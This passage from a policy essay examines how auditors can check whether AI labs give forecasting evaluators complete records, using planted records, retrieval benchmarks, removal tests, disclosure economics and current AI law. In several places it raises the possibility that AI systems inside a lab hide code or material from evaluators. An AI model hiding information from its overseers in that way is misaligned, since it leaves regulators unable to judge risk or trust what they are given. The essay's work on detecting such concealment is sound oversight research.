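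If 46 of the 50 arrive in readable form, the estimated delivery rate is 92%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 81% to 97%. If the lab's real records arrived at the same rate, a package that should contain 10,000 of them would be missing between about 300 and 1,900.

The estimate also depends on where the auditor planted the records:

| System | Planted | Arrived | Share of the lab's real records |
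|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | 20 | 20 | 10% |
| Document store | 15 | 15 | 20% |
| Chat | 15 | 11 | 70% |

All four lost records were planted in chat, which holds 70% of the real records but got only 30% of the planted ones. Weighting each system by its share of the real records lowers the estimated delivery rate to 81%. The four losses may also share a cause, such as an export that skips private channels. In that case, the delivery rate for private channels could be zero.

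The 92% applies only to records that the lab handles in the same way as the planted ones. A faulty connection drops planted and real records alike, so this test detects technical faults well. But someone who removes an alarming virology result has no reason to touch a planted note about a software update, so a lab could deliver all 50 planted records and still withhold every result that worries it. The auditor also can't plant records in a system they don't know about.

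Alarming planted records would be more realistic, but the evaluator might believe them. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) gave a small forecasting model one fabricated, misleading article for each of 489 questions. The articles swayed its forecasts on about 84% of the questions. The auditor should keep a list of the planted records and remove them all before the real forecast.

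### Asking what only one document can answer

Once a document has loaded, the auditor can test whether the evaluator can find it. For Heron, the auditor might ask how many of GPT-7's answers about growing viruses the graders considered useful in the March rerun. If the evaluator answers 66, it has found the report or another record of the result. The auditor should first ask the same question with the documents disconnected, in case the evaluator already knows or can guess the answer. For the same reason, Databricks discarded questions that models could answer from memory or a web search alone.

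The question should not contain the word "Heron", or it will test only whether the evaluator can search for a word. Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, hid single sentences in unrelated essays up to about 500,000 tokens (375,000 words) long. When they pasted in the whole text, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 80% of questions about the hidden sentences correctly and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 60%. When the models could search the text and read selected passages, both scored 100%. Belcak and colleagues attribute this to words shared by the questions and the hidden sentences. An evaluator's searches may miss an alarming chat message if they share no words with it.

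Even a well-worded question tells the evaluator that the test exists, so a correct answer shows only that the evaluator can find the report with that hint. To learn whether it found the report on its own, the auditor needs the log of searches and opened files from the original forecast.

### How well models read very large collections

A forecast of biological risk has to combine test results, safeguards and release plans that may be spread over many files. If seven files are relevant and the evaluator has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, it has only a 48% chance of finding them all.

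Databricks' test has 90 questions of about this difficulty, based on roughly 1,400 PDFs with 120,000 pages. The average question requires evidence from 6.7 documents. One asks how fast Medicare spending grew from 1990 to 1994. To answer it, the model has to find five annual reports and use the latest revised figure for each year rather than the one first published.

Four leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 37.5% with their makers' standard software and 52.8% with Databricks' software, which first converts the documents into clean text. Databricks sells that software, but the best of 11 academic teams in a competition scored higher, at 63.3%.

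*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of newer models on the same questions. A model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so in a long search it must condense or drop some of what it has read. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 21% when the software summarized its earlier reading automatically and 56% when the model decided what to summarize and when. The difference shrank at higher limits, and not every model benefited. When warned that space was running out, Claude Opus 5.5 usually gave an answer instead of reading on.

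An evaluator that stopped reading early would still produce a probability that looked no different from one based on the whole package. An auditor should therefore test the evaluator with the same software and limits it uses for real forecasts, and repeat the test whenever either changes.

Accuracy can also fall sharply as the collection grows. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CorpusQA*, wrote questions that require facts from a whole collection of documents, such as how many companies raised more cash from financing than from their operations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did well only on the smallest collections:

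| Size of collection | How Gemini 2.5 Pro read it | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128,000 tokens | All at once | 80% |
| 1 million tokens | All at once | 51% |
| 4 million tokens | In chunks, keeping notes | 22% |
| 10 million tokens | In chunks, keeping notes | 11% |

A standard search system that retrieved a limited number of passages scored 1% on the largest collections. Today's models would probably do much better, but a lab's chat and code could easily exceed 10 million tokens.

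Other tests used material more like a lab's. In *AGORA* (2026), which has 362 questions about archives of office documents, the best of eight models scored 59.4%. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), simple search systems retrieved 46% to 68% of the relevant documents from a collection of internal company knowledge.

An auditor can't rely on the evaluator to notice gaps either. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could spot deletions from poems, number sequences and code changes. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), models shown the original and edited versions scored 86% to 99.5% at spotting added text, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% for deleted text. Those models are now old, but the 2026 paper found a similar weakness in AI judges of clinical notes. In one case it describes, a judge approved a note that lacked a fact, while a fact-by-fact check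 found the omission. An evaluator might likewise notice more gaps if the auditor gives it a list of expected tests and asks about each.

### How a lab could supply everything and bury the important part

A lab could deliver every record and still make the alarming ones hard to find or understand. The crudest method is to add a lot of irrelevant material, but this may not work against a good search index. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) kept 100 questions and their evidence fixed while expanding the collection from about 100,000 to 800,000 documents. Its indexed search system's accuracy stayed between 70% and 74%. The added documents were web pages, though, and 500 nearly identical reports on routine virology tests might be more confusing.

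Scattering the evidence would probably hide it better, because models are much worse at combining facts than at finding one. The search method that gave Belcak and colleagues a perfect score on single hidden sentences produced perfect answers to only 52% to 54% of 1,600 questions about sets of financial reports, legal cases or academic papers. A lab could keep Heron's questions in one folder, GPT-7's answers in another and the grades in a contractor's spreadsheet, with no summary, so that each file looked unremarkable on its own. A busy team might also leave its files this way without meaning to hide anything.

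An auditor can measure the problem by planting a fact in pieces across several files. For example, the evaluator might have to combine three files to work out the result of an invented software test. The regulator could also require the lab to sign a short list of the records the lab expects to raise the forecast most. The lab could hardly claim to have disclosed Heron openly if it left the Heron test off that list.

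AI systems inside the lab might also hide material from evaluators, and Abaluck thinks it unlikely that anyone can prevent this entirely.

### Rerunning the forecast without a document

To see whether the Heron report affected the forecast, the auditor can remove it and run the forecast again. A model's forecasts vary from run to run, so the auditor needs several runs of each kind. Suppose ten runs with the report average 12%, ten without it average 7%, and the standard deviation in each group is 2 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is

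$$2\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}+\frac{1}{10}} \approx 0.9$$

The report raised the forecast by 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 7. Without the report, the forecast would have stayed below a 10% threshold.

Sarfati and colleagues ran a similar test on 354 forecasting questions. They removed one news article at a time, 1,303 in all, and compared the average forecast from three runs with reruns of the full prompt. In 460 cases, the forecast moved by more than 5 percentage points, though chance may have caused some of these shifts. In 107 of the 460, or 23%, the model's written reasoning changed no more than chance would explain. If the sealed explanations in Abaluck's plan are no more reliable than this small model's reasoning, the regulator cannot use them to tell which documents mattered.

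A forecast that doesn't change is harder to interpret. The evaluator may have ignored the report, reasonably judged it unimportant, or found the same result elsewhere. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) points out that removing one of several redundant sources changes little, whichever source the model relied on. If a chat thread and a set of slides also give Heron's result, the auditor has to remove them along with the report.

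Abbas and colleagues replaced a number, often a year, in every passage that contained it and asked the model the question again. A model that gave the new number had used the passages, and one that gave the old number had relied on memory. Across six small open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of answers came from memory. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those answers still cited a passage, so a citation is poor evidence that the model used the source.

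An auditor could change Heron's 66 useful answers to 16 in a copy of the package and see whether the evaluator's forecast falls. The auditor has to replace the old number everywhere it appears. Abbas and colleagues at first left the old numbers in the titles of passages, which roughly doubled the measured rate of answers from memory. The evaluator may also notice the change. The largest model that Abbas and colleagues tested objected to the altered source in about a quarter of cases. A stronger evaluator might conclude that the lab had falsified its records and raise its forecast for that reason.

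Removal tests can take many runs. *Jevidence* (2026) explains that testing every document takes one run for each, plus one with nothing removed. For 10,000 documents, that is 10,001 runs, or about 100,000 if the auditor repeats each ten times. The auditor can use fewer runs by removing the documents in 100 groups of 100, then testing individual documents only in the groups whose removal changes the evaluator's output. This shortcut can miss an important result if copies of it are in different groups.

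### Can forecast errors reveal omissions?

Abaluck's tests on frequent events, such as release dates and security incidents short of disaster, should show whether the evaluators' probabilities are accurate and whether inside information gives them an advantage. Abaluck does not suggest using errors in these forecasts to look for missing information, but that seems a reasonable extension.

Suppose the evaluator predicts 12 release dates, each of which it considers equally likely to be too early or too late. The lab then releases 10 of the 12 models earlier than predicted. If the forecasts were unbiased and their errors independent, the chance of at least 10 early releases would be

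$$\frac{66 + 12 + 1}{2^{12}} = \frac{79}{4096} \approx 1.9\%$$

This is unlikely to be bad luck. The evaluator may not be receiving the lab's real launch plans, but there are other possible explanations:

| Explanation | What the auditor would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Missing inputs | The error is specific to this lab and shrinks when the lab supplies more |
| Poor forecasting | The evaluator makes the same error about other labs, even with good records |
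| Changed plans | Dated records show that the lab moved the releases after the forecasts |

The errors may not be independent either. A single decision to speed up development could have brought forward all ten releases.

Missing information can go together with wrong forecasts. The model that Sarfati and colleagues studied was right 86% to 94% of the time when the supplied articles mentioned the answer, compared with 26% to 33% when they did not. But *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that adding recent news made some forecasts worse, partly because models relied on rumours or gave too much weight to the latest events. An evaluator could therefore make persistent errors even with a complete package.

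Comparing the evaluator with outsiders is more informative. If an evaluator with access to a lab's files predicts its release dates no better than a public prediction market, it probably either isn't receiving the launch plans or isn't using them. The auditor can then check the four stages to find where the plans were left out or ignored.

Each surprise also gives the auditor specific records to look for. If the evaluator expected a release in June and it came on March 10, the lab probably had a launch schedule, a safety approval and a booking of computing power for customers well before that date. The auditor can check whether these were in the January and February packages. If they were, the evaluator missed or misjudged them. If the packages left out any that existed and were covered by the request, the auditor has found an omission.

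An evaluator's accurate predictions of release dates are only weak evidence that it received material on other subjects. A lab could supply every launch plan but withhold Heron, and the evaluator would still predict releases very well.

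## What should follow when material is missing or may be missing?

After an auditor checks a lab's package, the evaluator still has to give a probability, even if the auditor found a gap that nobody can explain. If the auditor found no gap, something could still be missing. Abaluck suggests that evaluators' forecasts should allow for the possibility that AI models inside a lab are hiding code from them. They should also allow for people hiding test results.

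### What silence should do to an estimate

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a lab has a bad test result, and a 50% chance that the lab would hide such a result if it had one. The package contains no bad result. Of 100 such labs, 20 would have a bad result, and 10 of those would hide it. Those 10 and the 80 labs with no bad result would all have packages that show none, so the chance that this lab is hiding one is 10/90, or about 11%.

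An auditor now runs a check that catches 60% of hidden results, and finds nothing. The check would have exposed 6 of the 10 labs that hid a result, leaving 4 among the 84 that still look clean. The chance that the audited lab hid a result therefore falls to about 5%.

In general, if *p* is the chance that a bad result exists, *h* the chance that the lab would hide it and *d* the chance that the audit would catch it, the chance that a bad result exists after silence and a clean audit is

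$$\frac{p\,h\,(1-d)}{p\,h\,(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

The answer depends heavily on guesses about the lab:

| Chance that a bad result exists | Chance that the lab would hide it | After silence | After a clean audit that catches 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 50% | 11% | 4.8% |
| 20% | 90% | 18% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 50% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 17% |

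If the lab would always hide a bad result, its silence is uninformative and the estimate stays at 20%. The estimate also depends on what share of hidden results the audit catches. If an auditor claims to catch 60% but catches only 20%, the evaluator would arrive at 4.8% when the right figure was 9.1%.

In all these cases silence is mildly reassuring or neutral, because the evaluator does not know whether the lab has a result at all. Silence becomes a bad sign once the evaluator knows that the lab ran a particular test. Suppose job records show that all 100 labs ran it. Twenty got a bad result, and 10 of them withhold it. The other 80 got a reassuring result and have every reason to supply it, but 4 of them fail to because the report is unfinished or lost. Of the 14 silent labs, 10 have a bad result, so a lab's silence raises the estimated probability that its result was bad from 20% to 71%.

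An independent list is therefore useful even when the auditor cannot recover the missing report, because without the list the evaluator would have treated the lab's silence as slightly favorable evidence.

### Why sceptical readers can force disclosure

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that a seller with private information about a product will reveal it, even if it is unflattering, as long as buyers assume the worst about anything left unsaid. The argument works in steps. Suppose five labs have each measured their own risk, at 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9%. They may stay silent but cannot lie. The regulator knows these five figures but not which lab has which, so it gives every silent lab the average of the labs that might be silent:

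| Labs still silent | Regulator's estimate for a silent lab | Labs that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 9% | 5% | 1% and 3% |
| 5%, 7%, 9% | 7% | 5% |
| 7%, 9% | 8% | 7% |
| 9% | 9% | None |

The safest labs disclose their results to avoid looking average, which makes the remaining labs look worse, so the next safest disclose too. Eventually only the riskiest lab is silent, and everyone infers that its results are the worst. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked perfectly, a regulator would hardly need completeness audits, because leaving out a result would hurt a lab as much as supplying it.

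Ronald Dye showed in 1985 why the argument often fails. It requires the regulator to know that each lab has a result. If a lab might not have run the test, the regulator can't be sure that silence means a bad result, so a lab with a bad result can withhold it.

Suppose each of the five labs had only a 50% chance of running the test, and the regulator cannot tell which ones did. A silent lab may be one that never ran it, with an average risk of 5%, or one that ran it and disliked the result. If the labs that measured 7% and 9% stay silent, the regulator's best estimate for a silent lab is

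$$\frac{0.5 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 7\% + 0.1 \times 9\%}{0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 5.9\%$$

The 0.5 is the share of labs that did not run the test, and each 0.1 is the share that ran it and got that result. Both risky labs are better off at 5.9% than at their true figures, so they do not disclose them. A lab that measured 5% would still disclose.

If the chance that a lab has no result fell from 50% to 5%, the estimate for a silent lab would rise to about 8.2%. The lab that measured 7% would then disclose, and the one that measured 9% would gain little by hiding its result. A regulator can lower that chance by requiring labs to run specified tests on fixed dates, so that "we never ran it" is no longer an acceptable explanation. For tests that labs choose to run, job records can show whether they ran them.

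If testing is optional, a duty to disclose the results can discourage it, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed for sellers in 1985. A lab that expects an alarming result could likewise put off the virology test until after the release. This is another reason to require the test as well as the report.

### Are readers sceptical enough?

Unravelling also depends on readers drawing the right conclusion. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). In each round of their laboratory game, a sender saw a secret whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender could show it to a receiver or say nothing, but could not misreport it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high.

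If everyone reasoned as Grossman and Milgrom supposed, senders would reveal every number except perhaps 1, and receivers would guess 1 when a number was hidden. A completely trusting receiver would infer nothing from a hidden number and guess 3, the average of all five numbers. Senders with a 1 or a 2 would then hide their numbers, and the hidden numbers would average 1.5.

Real behaviour fell in between. Senders usually revealed high numbers and often hid low ones. Receivers allowed for this, but not enough, so their guesses after silence were too high on average. Senders anticipated this quite accurately, and those who expected high guesses hid more. Receivers became more sceptical when the experimenters told them the true number after each round.

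A regulator would rarely get that kind of feedback, because it may never find out what a silent lab was hiding. The game was also much simpler than an audit, because receivers knew that the sender had a number. When readers are unsure whether there is anything to disclose, as in Dye's model, it is harder to say how sceptical they should be.

An AI evaluator might do better or worse than these participants. A regulator could find out by giving it invented packages in which the job records list a test but the report is missing. If its forecasts hardly change, it is giving too little weight to the missing report. The regulator should also include packages in which the test plainly never ran, because an evaluator would be just as wrong to treat every missing report as a sign of wrongdoing.

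### What financial auditors do when a client restricts access

When financial auditors cannot get the evidence they need, they can modify their opinion instead of approving a company's accounts or accusing it of fraud. The international standard ISA 705 and its American counterpart, the PCAOB's AS 3105, both allow this.

Under ISA 705, the auditor gives a *qualified opinion* if the possible effects of the missing evidence are material but confined to part of the accounts. The report then approves the accounts "except for" that part. If the possible effects are material and pervasive, meaning that they could affect the accounts as a whole, the auditor gives a *disclaimer of opinion*, which states that the auditor has no opinion on the accounts. An *adverse opinion* requires enough evidence to conclude that the accounts are seriously wrong, so an auditor who merely lacks evidence cannot give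 one.

When managers restrict an auditor's access to evidence, ISA 705 requires the auditor to ask them to remove the restriction. If they refuse, the auditor tells the people who oversee the managers, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there is none and the possible effects on the financial statements are pervasive, the auditor should resign where that is practicable and lawful, and otherwise decline to give an opinion. AS 3105 is stricter, in that the auditor should ordinarily decline to give an opinion whenever a client significantly restricts the scope of the audit.

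An auditor's qualified opinion or disclaimer matters because other people act on it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally does not accept accounts whose auditor has qualified or disclaimed the opinion over restricted access, so a listed company has a strong reason to give its auditor access. A disclaimer from an AI evaluator would have much less effect if the lab could release its model anyway.

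### How an evaluator could report a gap

Suppose job records show that the lab developing GPT-7 ran a virology test in March, but the package has no result. As in the earlier example with a 10% threshold, the forecast would be about 17% if the result is alarming and about 1% if it is reassuring. The evaluator puts the chance that it is alarming at 40%. It has several options:

| Response | Reported forecast | Effect with a 10% threshold |
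|---|---|---|
| Average the two cases | About 7% | No action |
| Widen the range | 1% to 17% | Depends on which end the rule uses |
| Issue no forecast | None | Depends on how the rule treats a missing forecast |
| Assume the worse case | 17% | Pause |

The average is the most accurate forecast, since it reflects what the evaluator believes. But using it rewards a lab that hides an alarming result. The lab gets a risk estimate of 7% and no pause, when disclosure would have led to an estimate of 17% and a pause. Assuming the worse case removes this reward, but it overstates the risk in the 60% of cases where the result is reassuring.

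Reporting a wide range is more honest than reporting a single figure, but the rule must still specify which part of the range to compare with the threshold. If it uses the middle or the bottom, a lab can still benefit from withholding material, while using the top treats the lab the same way as assuming the worse case.

Abaluck's plan requires labs to get authorization for training runs and deployments above a specified level of forecast risk. Read literally, this rule would not cover a lab with no forecast, so if evaluators issue none because material is missing, that could be the best outcome for the lab. The rule would need to treat a missing forecast as one above the threshold.

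A disclaimer limited to one risk may also not show in the headline figure. If the evaluator gives 3% for cyberattacks and issues a disclaimer for biology, a rule that takes the highest available forecast will show 3%. Similarly, ISA 705 forbids financial auditors who disclaim an opinion on the accounts as a whole from approving one statement within them in the same report. The dashboard should mark the headline figure as incomplete whenever a disclaimer covers one of the risks behind it.

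A regulator could separate the forecast from the decision rule. The evaluator would report its average forecast, list the known gaps, and give the forecast for each gap if the missing material were unfavorable. The decision rule would use the worse forecast for any gap the lab had not explained by a deadline. This keeps the forecasts accurate enough to test against events, and a lab gains nothing by delaying its explanation.

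The worse-case rule works only for specific gaps. An evaluator can say what an alarming result from a known virology test would mean, but it cannot do this for a test it doesn't know exists. If it assumed the worst about everything that might be missing, it would have to conclude that every lab was over the threshold.

### Honest gaps and the right to explain

An objection to drawing an adverse inference is that most gaps are not deliberate. Reports go missing when a researcher leaves, an export fails or a test crashes. A small lab with untidy records could be treated worse than a large one that hides material well. If every gap led to a pause, regulators would soon stop trusting their own warnings.

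The usual remedy is to let the lab explain or correct the gap first. This is fairer, and it makes any remaining gap more likely to be concealment. Suppose an auditor finds 100 gaps, of which 90 are honest and 10 are concealment, and gives the labs two weeks to respond. The labs resolve 81 of the honest gaps by supplying the record or proving that it never existed, and they supply the missing material for 5 of the concealed ones. That leaves 9 honest gaps and 5 concealed ones, which raises the share of concealment from 10% to 36%. An adverse inference is then much more reasonable, although inferring deliberate concealment would still be wrong most of the time.

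American courts treat deliberate and careless loss of electronic evidence differently. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge must find that a party intended to deprive the other side of the lost information before telling the jury to presume it was unfavourable to that party. If the loss was careless but harmed the other side, the judge can order only the measures needed to cure the harm, such as letting the parties present evidence about the loss.

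This rule suits a lawsuit, where the inference may decide who wins. A forecast needs a lower standard because the evaluator is estimating a risk, and an unexplained gap is evidence about that risk whether or not anyone can prove intent. The regulator can raise the forecast risk at once and lower it when the missing record arrives, but it should fine or prosecute people only after a hearing.

The right to correct also needs limits. If a lab can hide Heron, wait for an auditor to notice and then hand it over without penalty, it loses nothing by hiding it. Supplying the record should remove the adverse inference from the forecast, but not the penalty for having hidden it. The deadline also has to be short, or a lab could release its model while still writing its explanation.

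### Making concealment unprofitable

A lab that hides a result hopes to gain something, such as avoiding a pause. Following the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, suppose the lab weighs that gain against the expected penalty. If *G* is the gain, *F* the penalty and *d* the chance of detection and punishment, hiding does not pay when

$$d \times F > G, \qquad \text{or} \qquad F > \frac{G}{d}$$

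With a 20% chance of detection, the penalty must be more than five times the gain. Suppose a three-month pause would cost the lab $1 billion:

| Chance of detection and punishment | Penalty needed to deter |
|---|---|
| 3% | More than $33 billion |
| 10% | More than $10 billion |
| 20% | More than $5 billion |
| 60% | More than $1.7 billion |

This assumes that the lab keeps its gain even if someone finds the omission. If detection leads to the pause the lab was trying to avoid, the penalty at a 20% chance of detection needs to be only four times the gain. Losing customers or investors would also count toward the penalty. However, detection does not always lead to punishment. If regulators detect 20% of concealed results but can prove intent in only half of those cases, the 10% row applies.

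Better audits and bigger penalties are therefore partly interchangeable. If an auditor raises the chance of detecting an omission from 20% to 60%, the necessary penalty falls by two-thirds. Encouraging employees to report omissions also lowers it. This helps because a $33 billion penalty is hardly credible, since a government might be reluctant to bankrupt a company it relies on, and the company would know this.

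Abaluck reserves sanctions for wilful concealment that materially impairs oversight of catastrophic risk, and proposes three escalating kinds. Large civil penalties are the easiest to impose, but they have to be enormous to matter to the richest labs. Suspending a lab's authorization to train or deploy frontier models imposes a cost that scales with the size of its business, without the regulator having to calculate the lab's profits. If a three-month pause costs a lab $1 billion, a suspension of more than 15 months would cost it over $5 billion. But suspension also harms customers and employees who had no part in the omission.

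Criminal liability falls on the people who decided to hide the result. A manager may care more about a small chance of prison than about any fine the company pays. Abaluck would rely on existing laws against false statements, obstruction and endangering the public, with heavier penalties where the concealment foreseeably created a catastrophic risk. One of the main federal laws, section 1001 of the criminal code, covers concealing a material fact from the government as well as lying to it. But in *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court overturned convictions for concealment because the defendant had no legal duty to disclose the facts. A regulator that wants to prosecute omissions should first make sure the law requires labs to supply the material.

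If a penalty requires proof that an omission was deliberate, careless omissions go unpunished. A regulator could add a smaller fine for any material omission, regardless of intent, and keep the severe penalties for deliberate ones. It could also set much lower fines for omissions that the lab reports itself. Otherwise, someone who hides a result and later regrets it has a strong incentive to keep hiding it.

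None of this directly deters an AI model. Abaluck suggests more oversight or tighter constraints for models that deliberately hide code from evaluators. Those constraints would burden the lab, which gives it a reason to look for such behaviour but also a reason not to report what it finds.

### What the law covers now

No law in force gives forecasting evaluators a right to a lab's records. Several laws and proposals do deal with incomplete or misleading information, and they differ in whether a simple omission counts:

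| Instrument | Does it cover omissions? | Largest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the Commission asked for the information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly false or misleading statements; also missing reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Knowing omissions from required documents, in the version passed in June 2025 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
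| FRONTIER Act | In part | $1 million per violation per day | Bill in Congress |
| White House accord | No enforceable duty | None | Voluntary |

The European rule comes closest to a duty of completeness. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The Commission must state the purpose of the demand, specify what it wants and set a deadline. Under Article 101, it can fine a company that intentionally or negligently ignores the demand or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading" information. Because negligence is enough, the Commission would not have to prove that anyone decided to hide Heron. It must tell the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine.

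Article 91's weakness is that what counts as a complete answer depends on what the Commission asks for. If it asks for every evaluation of biological risk that anyone started, an answer that leaves out Heron is incomplete. If it asks for the evaluations the company used in its safety assessment, the company might leave out Heron and still give a complete answer.

SB 53, the California law that also protects some whistleblowers, forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. An omission breaks this rule only if it makes something the lab said misleading. A lab that published "our tests found no serious biological risk" while holding Heron's results would probably break it, but a lab that said nothing about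 virology would not have made a false statement. SB 53 also penalizes large developers that fail to publish required documents or report critical safety incidents, so it covers some cases where a lab omits a whole report.

New York's RAISE Act originally went further. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 barred large developers from knowingly making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in the documents the act required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026, finds the same pattern in other states, where the most demanding bills stalled and modest ones that matched what companies already did became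 law.

Even the European fine might not deter the hypothetical lab above. If the lab's annual turnover is $40 billion, a 3% fine is $1.2 billion. With a 20% chance of detection, the expected cost is $240 million, against a gain of $1 billion. The American state penalties are too small to affect this calculation.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most relevant U.S. bill is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four co-sponsors on July 23. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader discussion draft that the two had released about seven weeks earlier. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares that draft with state laws. In early September, LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), listed no action since the bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was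 introduced.

The bill would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organization with a government licence. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending on AI development over three years. The organization would assess how well the developer controls catastrophic risks and report at least every six months to the Department of Commerce. The bill treats omissions differently depending on where they occur:

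- **Access for the assessors.** The developer must provide, on request, unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary. Refusal can cost up to $1 million a day.
- **The assessors' report.** It must describe any material limit on scope, access or information. The lead assessor certifies that the report omits nothing material, and the bill forbids knowing omissions.
- **The developer's follow-up report.** After each assessment, the developer sends the department its safety framework, a summary of the main findings and the assessors' opinion on whether its corrective actions are adequate. A material omission here can also cost up to $1 million a day, and the bill does not require the omission to be deliberate.
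- **Public reports on new models.** A developer may not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or convey a false impression about a subject the report has to cover. The bill makes an exception for reasonable statements in good faith.

Like a financial auditor's qualified opinion, the required description of limits on access tells readers what the assessors could not check. The ban on false impressions covers more than false statements. A report that described nine reassuring biological tests but left out Heron might give a false impression even if every sentence in it were accurate.

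The main gap in the bill is the phrase "upon request". The bill contains no general duty to volunteer everything relevant, so an assessor has to ask for the right things. A request for all evaluations would cover Heron, and leaving it out would arguably be a refusal of access. But an assessor who asked only about tests on the released version of GPT-7 could easily miss it. The lead assessor could then certify in good faith that the report omits nothing material, without knowing that the test existed.

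Daily penalties are a sensible way to handle omissions because they give the lab a reason to correct them early. If a court counted each day that Heron was missing, the penalty for 200 days would be up to $200 million. That is much more than under California's law, but far less than the $5 billion in the earlier example.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before a suspension, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger were too urgent. Wilfully breaking a suspension order could bring up to ten years in prison. A lab that merely refused to answer questions would not face suspension unless the secretary could show an imminent risk from other evidence. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government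 to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Abaluck's plan would therefore need separate legislation, at least where a forecast of such a risk triggered a pause.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The July commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* predicts that this would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. Labs would then be subject to one federal rule on access to records, which California lacks, but New York could no longer try a stricter rule on omissions.

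### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what it calls "super intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor risks, set up internal controls, have outside auditors or evaluators assess those controls, and have an independent committee of the board oversee the findings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

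A company that withheld a test from its assessor would breach the accord. That alone would not be illegal, but the company might break the law if it also misled investors or European regulators. The board committee could object only if it learned of the omission.

The accord also does not define who is qualified to assess a lab, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. In one of Desai's examples, an evaluator accepts a narrow scope, tests what it is shown and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants reports to state what the assessors examined and what they left out. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from accreditation rules, but the criticism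 is sound. A lab could choose a scope that excludes internal models, supply every record within it and truthfully announce that it had passed an independent assessment.
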